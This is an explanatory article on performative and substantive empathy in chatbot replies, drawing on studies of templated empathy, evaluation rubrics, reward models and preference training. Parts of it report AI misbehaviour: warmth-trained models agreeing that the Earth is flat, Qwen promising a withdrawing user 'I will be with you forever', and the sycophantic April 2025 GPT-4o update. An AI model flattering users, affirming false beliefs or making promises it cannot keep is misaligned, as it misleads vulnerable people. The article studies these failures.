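# Performative and substantive empathy in AI replies, and how evaluations penalise elaborate style

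## What is the difference between displaying empathy and engaging with a person's situation?

Performative empathy is language that displays care or understanding without showing a grasp of the person's situation or helping with it. Substantive empathy is a reply that is based on an accurate understanding of the person's situation and feelings, is specific to them, and gives them what they need. The distinction applies to people too, but it has become a practical question for chatbots because large language models can write warm, even literary prose about any misfortune. Researchers test whether a reply that sounds caring also deals with what the person wrote, and some tests give lower scores to replies that don't.

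For example, someone might write to a chatbot: "My cat has been missing since last night. I've had her three years and she has never lived outside. I think I left the back door open."

An AI might reply to someone who has lost a pet: "I'm so sorry to hear that. I understand how you feel. Losing a pet can be hard, and your feelings are valid. Please remember that you are not alone. I'm here to listen if you want to talk."

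Another reads, "Tonight your house is a held breath. Three years of soft footsteps have gone out like a tide, and every windowsill is a shore still waiting for its small ship. My heart is breaking with yours. Grief like this is love that has lost its way home, and you are carrying a whole ocean of it in the dark."

A third reply reads, "What a horrible night, especially if you keep thinking about the door. Indoor cats usually get out through an open door, and they tend to stay close, often within forty metres. I'd go out after dark with a torch and look slowly under sheds, porches and thick bushes, starting from the back door. You could also ask the neighbours on each side if you can check their gardens. Have you searched anywhere yet?"

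The first two replies are performative. The first uses templated empathy, meaning wording or structure that a writer reuses across people and situations. If "pet" were changed to "job", the same reply would suit someone who had just lost their job. The second shows over-elaboration, meaning more description, metaphor, intensity or length than the content needs. It mentions the three years only to build an image, and it is written as if the cat were gone for good, when it has been missing for one night.

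The third reply shows attunement, which means tracking the specific details and emotional signals in what the person said. The owner mentioned the door, probably with some guilt, and the reply speaks to that. The details also change the advice. Huang, Coradini and colleagues (2018), in *Search Methods Used to Locate Missing Cats*, surveyed owners about 1,210 missing cats. Among cats that turned up alive, those that never went outside were a median of 39 metres from home, against 300 metres for cats that roamed unsupervised. So "she has never lived outside" tells a careful reader where to look. Owners recovered about a third of the cats alive within a week and half within a month, which makes the elegy in the second reply premature as well as unhelpful. (The respondents chose to take part, and the evidence that searching on foot improves the odds was suggestive rather than firm.)

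Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, discuss nearly the same case: a user's cat of three years has disappeared, and a machine answers, "I'm sorry, you must be very upset". The answer identifies the right emotion, but the user finds it "hollow, insincere, rigid, and mechanical". The paper explains this using relevance theory, which holds that listeners expect an utterance to be worth the effort of understanding it. A generic answer leaves the user to work out what it has to do with their own cat. This is an interpretation, not a measured effect, but it explains how a reply can be accurate and still feel empty.

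Substantive empathy need not include advice. In a sample message from FACET, a test set built by Lv and colleagues, a wife describes taking the day off to cook an anniversary dinner. Her husband came home at ten without a gift, though the week before he had reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. The weak sample reply says she must be very sad and suggests talking to him. The strong one offers no plan, but points out that he remembered a stranger's birthday and forgot their anniversary, and that she still held herself together through the meal. Lv and colleagues interpret her as needing someone to see exactly what had hurt.

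### The parts of empathy, and two meanings of "sincere"

Psychologists usually divide empathy into parts. Depow and Inzlicht (2025) list three in *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life*: emotion sharing (feeling what the other person feels), perspective taking (seeing things from their point of view) and compassion (warmth or concern for them). The three tend to occur together but can occur separately. Other researchers call them emotional, cognitive and motivational empathy, and describe the last as wanting to help.

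Readers can also credit a reply with one part of empathy and not another. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), people read relationship advice written by humans and by GPT-4 and rated each part separately on a five-point scale. GPT-4's advice scored higher for seeming to detect the other person's emotional state (4.08 against 3.56) and for seeming motivated to engage with them (4.23 against 3.92). There was no reliable difference for seeming to have experienced similar emotions or situations. The researchers had picked the texts that earlier readers found most human-sounding, so the scores do not describe ordinary chatbot prose.

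Each part of empathy has typical wording. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) lists ten "tactics" that a coder can identify in a text. "I'm so sorry to hear that" signals a shared feeling, a paraphrase of the person's story signals perspective-taking, and advice or an offer of help signals concern. But anyone can produce this wording without the feeling, perspective-taking or concern that normally accompanies it. The first cat reply contains sorrow, reassurance and an offer to listen, yet someone could have written it without reading past the word "cat".

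Human therapists face a version of this problem. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found that therapist empathy predicted how well therapy went, with a moderate correlation of 0.28. The standard verbal technique for conveying empathy is reflection, in which a therapist tells the client what they have understood from the client's words. Elliott (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, concluded that using reflections is not enough to help clients, because timing, delivery and adjustment to the client also matter.

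The word "insincere" is ambiguous when applied to a chatbot's replies, such as the first two about the cat. In one sense, a reply is sincere if the writer feels what it expresses. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that scholars have denied that AI can have this kind of empathy, because a system without emotions cannot share any. Readers cannot settle the question from the text, since "My heart is breaking with yours" reads the same whether or not the writer feels anything, just as it would in a condolence card.

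In the other sense, a reply is sincere when its content supports its warm words. If a reply includes "I understand", the rest of it should show some understanding. If it includes "I want to help", it should offer some help, or at least a question that would lead to it. Anyone reading the conversation can check this. Ordinary users seem to recognise both sides. Participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) described empathy partly as internal processes (understanding, resonating, caring) and partly as outward actions (expressing, helping).

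In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) recast the psychologists' three parts of empathy as seven kinds of observable behaviour, such as recognising the user's goals, choosing the right moment for advice, and remembering what the user said earlier. They then asked 109 employees of a technology company to rate chatbot replies in their own conversations. One participant, worried about several projects at once, received seven productivity tips and wrote back that this was "kind of overwhelming". The chatbot apologised for overwhelming them and supplied another list. The participant rated that reply "Poor" and called its empathy "superficial". The second list contradicted the apology, which is enough to explain the rating without a theory of whether machines feel.

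A warm reply can also promise more than the system can do. In *Who Cares?*, Branch and Covaci had GPT-5.2 answer the same requests in a warm style and in a neutral, procedural one, with roughly the same practical direction in each. When a person in crisis asks for company, the warm version says "I can stay with you in this conversation". Branch and Covaci read this as an implied promise of accompaniment that the software cannot keep once the session ends. In another pair, a public service's chatbot says it is sorry about a rejected application, and so appears to side with the applicant against the institution it represents. Branch and Covaci based these readings on composed examples and did not test them on users, but a reader who knows what the system is can see both problems in the text.

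Evaluations can test only the second kind of sincerity, because a judge has only the words and the situation to go on. Whether the lack of the first kind is a reason to object to such replies is a separate question.

### Four different faults

Critics of chatbot empathy tend to conflate several complaints, including formulaic wording, excess length, exaggerated feeling and ornate figurative language. These four are separate problems. The second cat reply has the last two, but either can occur without the other.

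A formulaic reply can be brief and restrained. The first cat reply is 38 words long, contains no metaphor and claims no strong emotion, but it is flawed because it could have been sent to anyone.

A reply can be too long even when its content is specific and its tone restrained. If the third reply included another fifteen steps on microchip registers, humane traps, shelter opening hours and poster design, every item might be correct and meant for this owner, who needs to go outside with a torch now. Word count alone does not identify the fault, because the third reply is about twice as long as the first yet wastes less of the reader's time. Suh and colleagues found no significant effect of reply length on users' ratings of the replies' empathy, although participants complained about long lists of suggestions. Overload may bother people more than length itself.

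An AI can exaggerate feeling in a few literal words. "I am absolutely devastated for you" is short and has no imagery, but it is out of proportion when the user's cat has been missing for a night and the user sounds worried and guilty rather than bereaved. The AI can overstate the emotion it claims to feel, the emotion it attributes to the user, or both.

One of the FACET examples uses figurative language well. A user has spent a long time planning a day at an amusement park, and her boyfriend cancels to see his friends. The reply that Lv and colleagues present as attuned begins "That must have felt like a balloon deflating all at once", then returns immediately to what happened by mentioning how much thought she had put in. The image is common, but it matches the size and suddenness of her disappointment. A metaphor becomes ornament when it replaces the person's situation, as the tide and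 the windowsills do in the cat example. A rule against all metaphor would therefore penalise good replies, and evidence that people dislike templates does not show that they dislike imagery.

### How a reply gets a score

An evaluation of empathy needs messages, replies and a judge. The judge may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to score or compare other models' replies. Both use a rubric, a written set of criteria. A rubric can be as short as the one-sentence statements that Festor and colleagues asked people to agree or disagree with, or it can fill a page and include sample good and bad replies, like the one for the LLM judge in FACET.

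Judges score replies mainly by giving a single reply a number or by choosing the better of two replies to the same message, which is called a pairwise comparison. *FACES* (2026), a paper on an emotional-support system that uses images as well as text, includes both methods. An LLM judge rates empathy from 1 to 5, and separately picks the better of two anonymised replies or declares a tie. In *HEART* (2026), human raters and several LLM judges compare a human reply with a model's reply to the same conversation. The human raters do not know which is which.

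On a numerical scale, one judge's 4 may be another's 3, and a judge's scoring may drift as they tire. Comparisons avoid this problem, but their wins and losses still have to be turned into a ranking. Many evaluations use the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Each win moves points from the loser to the winner, and an unexpected win moves more. A larger gap between two models then means a higher expected win rate for the higher-rated one. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 100 points predicts about 64 wins in every 100 comparisons, and a lead of 400 predicts about 91.

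Elo ratings predict win rates only roughly. In the Chinese half of FACET, GPT-5 was rated 389 points below Kimi-k2. The Elo formula, which comes from chess, implies that GPT-5 would get about 10% of the wins between them, and it got 11.5%. In the English half, it was 314 points behind, which implies about 14%, but it got 1.4%. The ratings average five separate skills, and a single number per model can't show how it does against each opponent. Elo ratings are also purely relative, so even the top-rated model may be bad.

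Empathy ratings measure perceived empathy, or how empathic a reply seems to the person or model rating it, so it matters who the rater is. Most evaluations use outside readers, who see a stranger's message and imagine how that person would feel about the reply. The person who asked for help knows things that the transcript leaves out. In the study by Suh and colleagues, one participant opened with "simple steps to adopt", received an answer about adopting a child, and later explained that the question was about adopting leadership skills. The same participant also marked the chatbot down for not providing videos, despite never asking for any.

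Asking outside raters to imagine themselves as the user may not make their judgments match the user's. In a pilot for *EMPA* (2026), annotators rated replies while playing the part of particular users, including elite climbers and people with rare diseases. They disagreed substantially and fell back on stereotypes. *EMPA* adds that the same reply can comfort one person and seem patronising to another. In such cases, there is no single correct score for annotators to agree on.

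There is some evidence from medicine that the recipient's view deserves extra weight. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients and their oncologists rated the oncologist's empathy in the same consultation, and their ratings barely correlated (0.12). Only the patients' ratings were associated with lower anxiety and greater satisfaction afterwards. That study compared patients with the oncologists themselves, not with neutral observers. For psychotherapy, *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* cites two meta-analyses in which clients' perceptions predicted success better than those of therapists or observers. However, in a 2018 analysis by Elliott and colleagues, ratings by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcomes better than tests of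 empathic accuracy did. Seeming empathic evidently has some value, which an evaluator who considers only accurate understanding would miss.

Favourable ratings can also miss differences between replies, though. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), lay evaluators rated supportive replies as broadly similar in helpfulness and desirability, even though the replies behaved quite differently. One of those behaviours was reinforcing the user's own interpretation of events, which evaluators had trouble spotting even when told to look for it. The owner of the missing cat is the best judge of whether the third reply was comforting, and the only one who knows whether the garden has already been searched. Someone who has studied lost cats would be a better judge of whether forty metres is a sensible distance.

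## What do chatbots write when they respond empathically?

A chatbot asked to comfort someone usually expresses sorrow, restates the problem, calls the person's feelings understandable and then gives advice. Gueorguieva and colleagues coded more than 4,500 replies phrase by phrase and found this sequence in most of the replies by language models and much less often in those by people. They measured how formulaic the structure of a reply is, and their work provides little evidence about imagery or literary wording. Most of the evidence on those comes from news, fiction and essays.

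### Ten tactics

The coding marks which phrases in a reply belong to each of the ten tactics. The examples are what someone might write to the owner of the missing cat. The letters stand for the seven tactics that occur in the template described below.

| Tactic | Code | What the phrase does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | Gives the writer's own reaction | "I'm so sorry." |
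| Empowerment | E | Praises or encourages the person | "You'll handle this well." |
| Validation | V | Treats the feeling as normal | "Anyone would be worried." |
| Paraphrasing | P | Restates the situation or feeling | "You think you left the door open." |
| Reappraisal | R | Offers another way to see it | "One night isn't long for a lost cat." |
| Information | I | Supplies a fact or resource | "Indoor cats usually stay close." |
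| Advice | A | Suggests an action | "Search the garden after dark." |
| Self-disclosure | | Tells of the writer's own experience | "Mine got out last year." |
| Assistance | | Offers the writer's own help | "I can make you a poster." |
| Questioning | | Asks for information or reflection | "Where have you looked?" |

In Study 1, 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies to 101 Reddit posts, as if to a close friend. The posts were about relationships, family, work or school, travel and mental health. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered all 101 posts, giving 303 model replies. Three raters coded a shared sample of 100 replies by hand and agreed fairly well (0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). One of them then coded the rest.

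Study 2 was larger and used newer models. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 wrote 2,962 replies to 1,000 other Reddit posts. The researchers compared these with the most upvoted comment of at least 100 words under each post. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the coding this time. When tested on the hand-coded replies from Study 1, it had an average F1 score of 0.70. F1 accounts for both missed tactics and false alarms, and a perfect coder scores 1. Claude did worse on validation (0.59) and reappraisal (0.45), so the percentages from Study 2 are less reliable.

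In Study 1 the models paraphrased in 97 to 100% of their replies, validated in 90 to 96% and gave advice in 89 to 99%. The human writers paraphrased in 91% of theirs and gave advice in 89%. A typical reply from either group contained about five different tactics, but the models used nearly the same five from reply to reply, while people varied theirs more. *HEART* likewise found that people used a wider range of support strategies.

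Questions were rare in the models' replies, appearing in 11% of Llama 3.1's, 6% of GPT-4 Turbo's and 1% of Qwen2.5's. None of the models' replies disclosed a personal experience, whereas 17% of the human replies did. A model would have to invent such an experience, so that gap is defensible. The lack of questions is harder to defend, because a helper often can't tell what someone needs without asking. The set-up may have discouraged questions, since the poster couldn't answer them, but the human writers were in the same position.

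### The template

Once coded, a reply becomes a string of letters. Gueorguieva and colleagues merged repeats, so four suggestions in a row count as one A. They then looked for a pattern that fitted as many of the model replies as possible while covering as much of each one as possible. They wrote it as a regular expression, a notation that programmers use to describe sequences of characters:

`X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

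Square brackets mean any one of the letters inside them, a plus sign means one or more of the preceding item, and a question mark makes that item optional. Matching starts at the beginning of the reply. A matching reply may open with an emotional expression, must continue with some mix of paraphrasing and validation, may then include one more emotional expression or some encouragement, and must go on to advice, information or further paraphrasing.

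The cat reply that recommended searching with a torch fits this template. "What a horrible night" is validation (V), and "especially if you keep thinking about the door" is paraphrasing (P). The facts about indoor cats (I) come next, followed by the suggestions about where to look and whom to ask, which merge into a single A. VP satisfies `[PV]+`, IA satisfies `[AIP]+`, and the optional items are absent. The reply's closing question has no place in the template, so the template covers four of the five coded items, or 80% of the reply.

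The first cat reply, the all-purpose condolence, does not fit. It opens with an X, and its next three sentences are all validation, so they merge into one V. An offer to listen follows, where the template needs advice, information or a paraphrase. The template evidently detects an order of moves, and a reply can follow that order while being specific and useful. Gueorguieva and colleagues say as much: they call the replies templated as a description, without a value judgement, and note that the models often refer back to what the person wrote. Nor do the letters record wording, so two replies can fit without sharing a sentence. (Lv and colleagues counted stock openings and closings separately.)

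The researchers also tested longer versions. The longest adds two more rounds of `[VXER]+[AIP]+`, meaning some reassurance or reframing followed by more advice, information or paraphrasing. Replies that completely fit a shorter version also count as matches.

| Writer | Replies that fit the basic template | Share of those replies covered | Replies that fit the longest template | Share of those replies covered |
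|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology-trained people (Study 1) | 61% | 47% | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 50% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92% | 58% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91% | 60% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit commenters (Study 2) | 12% | 45% | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 50% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 88% | 55% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 62% | 36% | 60% | 81% |

The researchers built the template from the replies in Study 1, so a close fit there was partly guaranteed. The template also fitted most of the model replies in Study 2, which is better evidence that the pattern is real. The fit weakened most in the Qwen family, from 90% to 60%, so a new version of a model can differ from the last. All six models are older than the ones most people use now.

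The gap between models and people is hard to interpret. Paraphrasing can satisfy both the opening and the later part of the basic template, so a reply that validates and then paraphrases fits even if it contains no advice. The longest version of the template accepts seven of the ten tactics and mainly rules out self-disclosure, questions and offers of help. Reddit commenters talked about their own experience in 68% of their comments, and a comment that begins with the commenter's own divorce doesn't fit. This habit probably explains some of the difference between the Reddit comments, 6% of which fitted, and the model replies, 60–83% of which did. The psychology-trained writers disclosed less, and 40% of their replies fitted. A few of these writers may have used AI, since the researchers took no strict measures to prevent it, and that would make the human replies look more templated than they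 were.

One of GPT-4 Turbo's replies illustrates the longer pattern. The poster had been flying into rages over a video game and harming themselves. The reply expresses sorrow, calls the poster's passion for the game understandable, and praises them for recognising the problem. It then lists six numbered strategies, including time limits, breathing exercises, jumping jacks and seeing a therapist, and reminds the poster that they are not alone. It mentions the self-harm once, near the start, and contains no questions about it.

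Even so, readers rated the model replies as more empathic. In Study 1, 500 people scored replies from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71, and the three models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. Each person saw only four to eight replies by a mixture of writers, too few to notice a model repeating itself. The ratings compare writers rather than structures, so they don't establish that readers preferred the model replies because of the template.

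### Length and tone

The models in Study 1 were told to write 100 to 150 words. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 234 anyway, the same as the human writers, who had no limit. Qwen2.5 averaged 166 and Llama 3.1 averaged 147. The reply about the video game is more than 300 words long. These figures show how closely the models followed a limit, so we can't tell from them how much the models would write without one.

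Other comparisons suggest that chatbots write more than professionals do. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found that answers from all three models were longer and harder to read than therapists' answers to the same kinds of question, with more hedging and less use of the first person. Some of the extra text may be useful, but it gives a distressed reader more to get through.

Research on the feeling expressed in chatbot replies has mostly measured how positive it is. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) compared replies to people who had suffered verbal harassment, using software that scores a text by the categories its words fall into. On emotional tone, where a higher score is more positive, the models averaged 77, mental health professionals 27 and lay people 26. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* found only a slight difference in sentiment, so the size of the gap may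 depend on the task and the measure. Neither result shows that the models exaggerate feeling, because a positive reply to someone who has just received abuse might be encouraging or badly out of proportion, and a score for the whole reply doesn't distinguish between the two. The same software also gave the models the highest marks for "authenticity" (46, against 36 for the professionals and 29 for lay people), which suggests that counting words reveals little about sincerity.

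How a model writes also depends on its instructions. Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, had people and GPT-4 write relationship advice. Some of the instructions added that readers would try to spot AI-generated texts and that the goal was to seem human. This raised readers' ratings of how human GPT-4's advice seemed by 39%, but made almost no difference to the advice that people wrote. Measurements of a model's ordinary prose therefore describe a default that a few sentences of instruction can change.

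### Literary vocabulary and "slop"

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed comparison of grammar and vocabulary in human and model writing. They took thousands of English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, speech, blogs and film scripts. They gave each model roughly the first 500 words of a text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author wrote next.

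GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". It used nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, about twice as often as people did. "Camaraderie" appeared at 162 times the human rate, "palpable" and "solace" at 95 times each, and "tapestry" at 155 times, in 23% of GPT-4o's texts. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that such words may reflect a tendency to write "grandiose, if hollow, summative sentences". Versions of Llama 3 that had not been trained to follow instructions wrote much more like people.

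Many of these words would stand out more in a news report than in a novel. Reinhart and colleagues did not test replies to distressed people. *Antislop* (2025), which describes a way to find each model's overused words and phrases, warns that the list will differ between creative and professional writing. A list for emotional support would presumably differ from both.

Essays also become less personal when people write them with a model. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), these essays had 50% fewer pronouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote alone. The drop in pronouns reflected a shift away from arguments based on the writer's own experience.

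*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people use a larger vocabulary than models and vary their phrases more. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 2,787 times in its model-written texts and 870 times in its large human collection. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* found that models used a wider vocabulary in their answers than therapists did. These findings are compatible because they measure different things. A model can avoid repeating words within one answer and still reuse the same phrases across thousands of answers, just as its replies contain a normal mix of tactics but the same mix each time. A reply that seems fluent and varied on its own may therefore seem less so to someone who talks to the chatbot every night.

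"Slop" has become the popular name for poor AI-generated text. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what the word means. They drew up seven categories from the answers: density, relevance, factuality, bias, structure, coherence and tone. Three professional copy-editors then marked examples in news articles and in short answers to search queries.

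The editors often marked the same passages. Between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor highlighted overlapped with another's. But they hardly agreed on which whole texts were slop (kappa between −0.12 and 0.11), though kappa tends to be low when few texts get the label, as here. Irrelevance, thin content and poor tone were the best predictors of the label across both kinds of text, but in the answers to search queries, factual errors and bad structure mattered most. So editors apply different standards to different kinds of writing. Shaib and colleagues did not ask them about emotional support. The scheme also has no category for ornate language, which would mostly fall under tone, where the editors agreed no better than chance (kappa 0.01).

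### Metaphor

No published study appears to have counted metaphors in chatbots' replies to distressed people. Gueorguieva and colleagues had no code for figurative language, so they would probably have coded "Tonight your house is a held breath" as paraphrasing, the same as "your cat is missing". The cat elegy, with its tides and windowsills, has a recognisable style, but it is unknown how often chatbots write that way to people in distress.

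*Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) used two annotators to identify similes, metaphors, antithesis and hyperbole in Persian texts by people and by six models. GPT-4.1 used the most figures of speech of any model and put similes in all 100 of its texts, while the human writers used a more balanced mix. The models were meant to write literary text, so these results may not apply to supportive replies. The researchers had also planned to use language models as annotators, but Claude and GPT-4o kept confusing similes with metaphors. That problem would have to be solved before anyone could use models to count metaphors in thousands of supportive replies.

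The one count from real chatbot traffic covers two words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. An optional personality called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin". A figurative habit can evidently spread quickly through a product and be concentrated in one setting. OpenAI did not report figures for emotional conversations.

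### Changes over a long conversation

We can't tell from single replies whether a model's manner changes as a conversation goes on. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in three open models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, using activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes. They had each model play up to 275 characters, such as a consultant, a poet and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average of all the roles from the activations of the model's normal assistant manner to get a direction they called the "Assistant Axis". A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual manner.

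The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability were among those that moved the models furthest from that end.

In a different experiment, Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from the assistant end while asking questions such as "Who are you?" With an extreme push, Llama and Gemma shifted to "mystical, poetic prose", whereas Qwen often invented a human life story. Emotional conversations may also make chatbots poetic, but the two results don't establish this. Lu and colleagues did not count imagery in the therapy-like conversations, where the users were simulated and the activations were not pushed. *Characterizing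 Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses real conversations and codes chatbot messages for metaphysical themes and claims to have feelings, but not for metaphors. A message can have either feature without containing a metaphor.

The transcripts from Lu and colleagues are better evidence of exaggerated feeling. In one, a simulated user tells Qwen they are afraid to discuss a traumatic experience with anyone, and gradually withdraws from other people. When the user proposes going off-grid, Qwen answers, "I will walk with you there". When the user vows never to talk to anyone else, it answers, "I will be with you forever". The problem is that Qwen makes a promise it cannot keep to someone who is cutting off everyone else, in a conversation where it also missed a possible allusion to suicide. The lines themselves contain hardly any imagery.

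## Why do models learn this manner, and what have developers done about it?

Chatbots seem to get their manner mostly from the later stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to predict ordinary text. Reinhart and colleagues found that Llama 3 models at that stage write much more like people than they do after later training, although this is only indirect evidence about replies to distressed people.

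OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages of ChatGPT's training. The model first learns to imitate a broad set of ideal replies written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, it then writes replies to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them using a set of reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals concern whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it.

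A model can learn this manner from the ideal replies it is trained to imitate, or from preference training, which trains it towards replies that human or model raters prefer. If many of the ideal replies open with "I'm so sorry to hear that", the model will copy the opening even if no rater ever preferred it. But most explanations of performative empathy concern preference training.

### How preference training can favour display

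Suppose a company is collecting preferences about replies to the owner of the missing cat. A rater reads the owner's message and two replies, picks the better one, and moves on to an unrelated task. The rater can quickly notice warmth and fluency. Judging whether the advice fits takes longer, because the rater has to reread the message and realise that an indoor cat calls for different advice. The rater never finds out whether the owner looked under the neighbour's porch or found the cat there.

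Raters in a comparison like this also can't spot formulaic wording, because they see "I understand how you feel" once and can't know that the model writes it to everyone. The readers in the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues were in much the same position.

Training can require far more ratings than people have time to give, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each reply a score, r. A standard formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater will prefer reply A to reply B:

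`P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(rA - rB))`

This is the Elo formula on a different scale. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Suppose 100 raters compare a warm, generic reply with a plainer one that fits the owner's situation. Thirty check both replies against the message and choose the plain one. The other seventy judge by tone and choose the warm one. To predict a 70% win rate, the reward model has to score the warm reply about 0.85 higher. The data don't record why the seventy chose it, and those raters may have assumed that it fitted the situation.

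The reward model then scores replies that no one has rated. If warmly worded replies tended to win across thousands of comparisons, the reward model will tend to score warm wording higher, even where it is out of place. The chatbot's training favours whatever raises the score. A sympathetic sentence raises it for almost any message, while working out what "she has never lived outside" implies helps only in the reply to that message.

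Preference training need not produce empty replies. Raters who check whether a reply fits the user's message score empty ones lower, and a reply that is both warm and specific should beat one that is only warm. The argument also explains some of the four faults better than others. It gives a clear reason to expect formulas, and some reason to expect exaggerated feeling if raters take stronger emotion as a sign of greater care. It explains excess length only if raters like long replies, as users often do, and ornate imagery only if they admire it.

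A developer can select for a manner without being able to describe it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-4o in August 2024 because experiments and feedback showed that users tended to prefer the new version. It said it would have liked to explain exactly how the replies differed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem.

An LLM judge can replace the human raters. It can apply a long rubric without tiring, so a developer can instruct it to check for fit. But it has no more information than a human rater about what happened to the cat. Human raters' biases also partly cancel out over many comparisons, while a judge that overrates polished prose may do so every time. *EMPA* warns that a judge asked for a direct verdict can "over-credit fluency or rhetoric". It recommends that the judge check each criterion separately and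 cite evidence, and that a fixed rule combine the results.

*EMPA* also claims more broadly that metrics which models can exploit lead them to "overproduce templated or exaggerated empathy". The paper assumes this in a table of reasons for the benchmark's design. It illustrates a related problem with one conversation, in which verbose replies earn high marks for intensity but don't give the kind of support the simulated user needs. Measuring the claimed effect would require something like training the same model under two scoring rules and counting the templated replies each version writes.

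### What happens when researchers train models to be warmer

Imitation alone can make a model warmer, and can change more than its tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) defined warmth as how much a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions, which is closer to perceived than to substantive empathy.

Researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and facts. The rewrites used expressions of empathy, validating language and a more informal tone. The researchers then trained five 2024 models on them: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the resulting models seemed warmer.

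The original and warm versions of each model then answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models made more errors on all four tasks, and the size of the gap depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
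|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tasks. In one example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model corrects them. The warm model says it is sorry they feel that way and agrees that the Earth is flat.

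Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smaller Llama on one test, so the training had not simply damaged them. Training three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style had effects ranging from a 3-point rise in error rates to a 13-point fall. Warm replies were shorter than the originals, averaging 734 characters against 877, but a 7-point gap remained after adjusting for length. Instructing models to be warm, rather than training them, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

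These results weaken the assumption that developers can make a model warmer without changing the content of its replies. Keeping the facts the same in every training example did not prevent the errors. However, the researchers did not count templates or metaphors, and their main tests used questions with right answers, whereas most requests for comfort have no right answer. They did find early signs that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice.

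Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People often soften the truth to be kind, so warm wording and inaccuracy may occur together in the text that models learn from. Or human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier preference training, and the new training brought that out. Examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, might help a model stay both warm and accurate, but the researchers did not test this.

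### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already run into a similar problem in a product that 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. In its release notes, OpenAI described "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. But the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

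OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". On 2 May it gave more detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user ratings had probably made the shift worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

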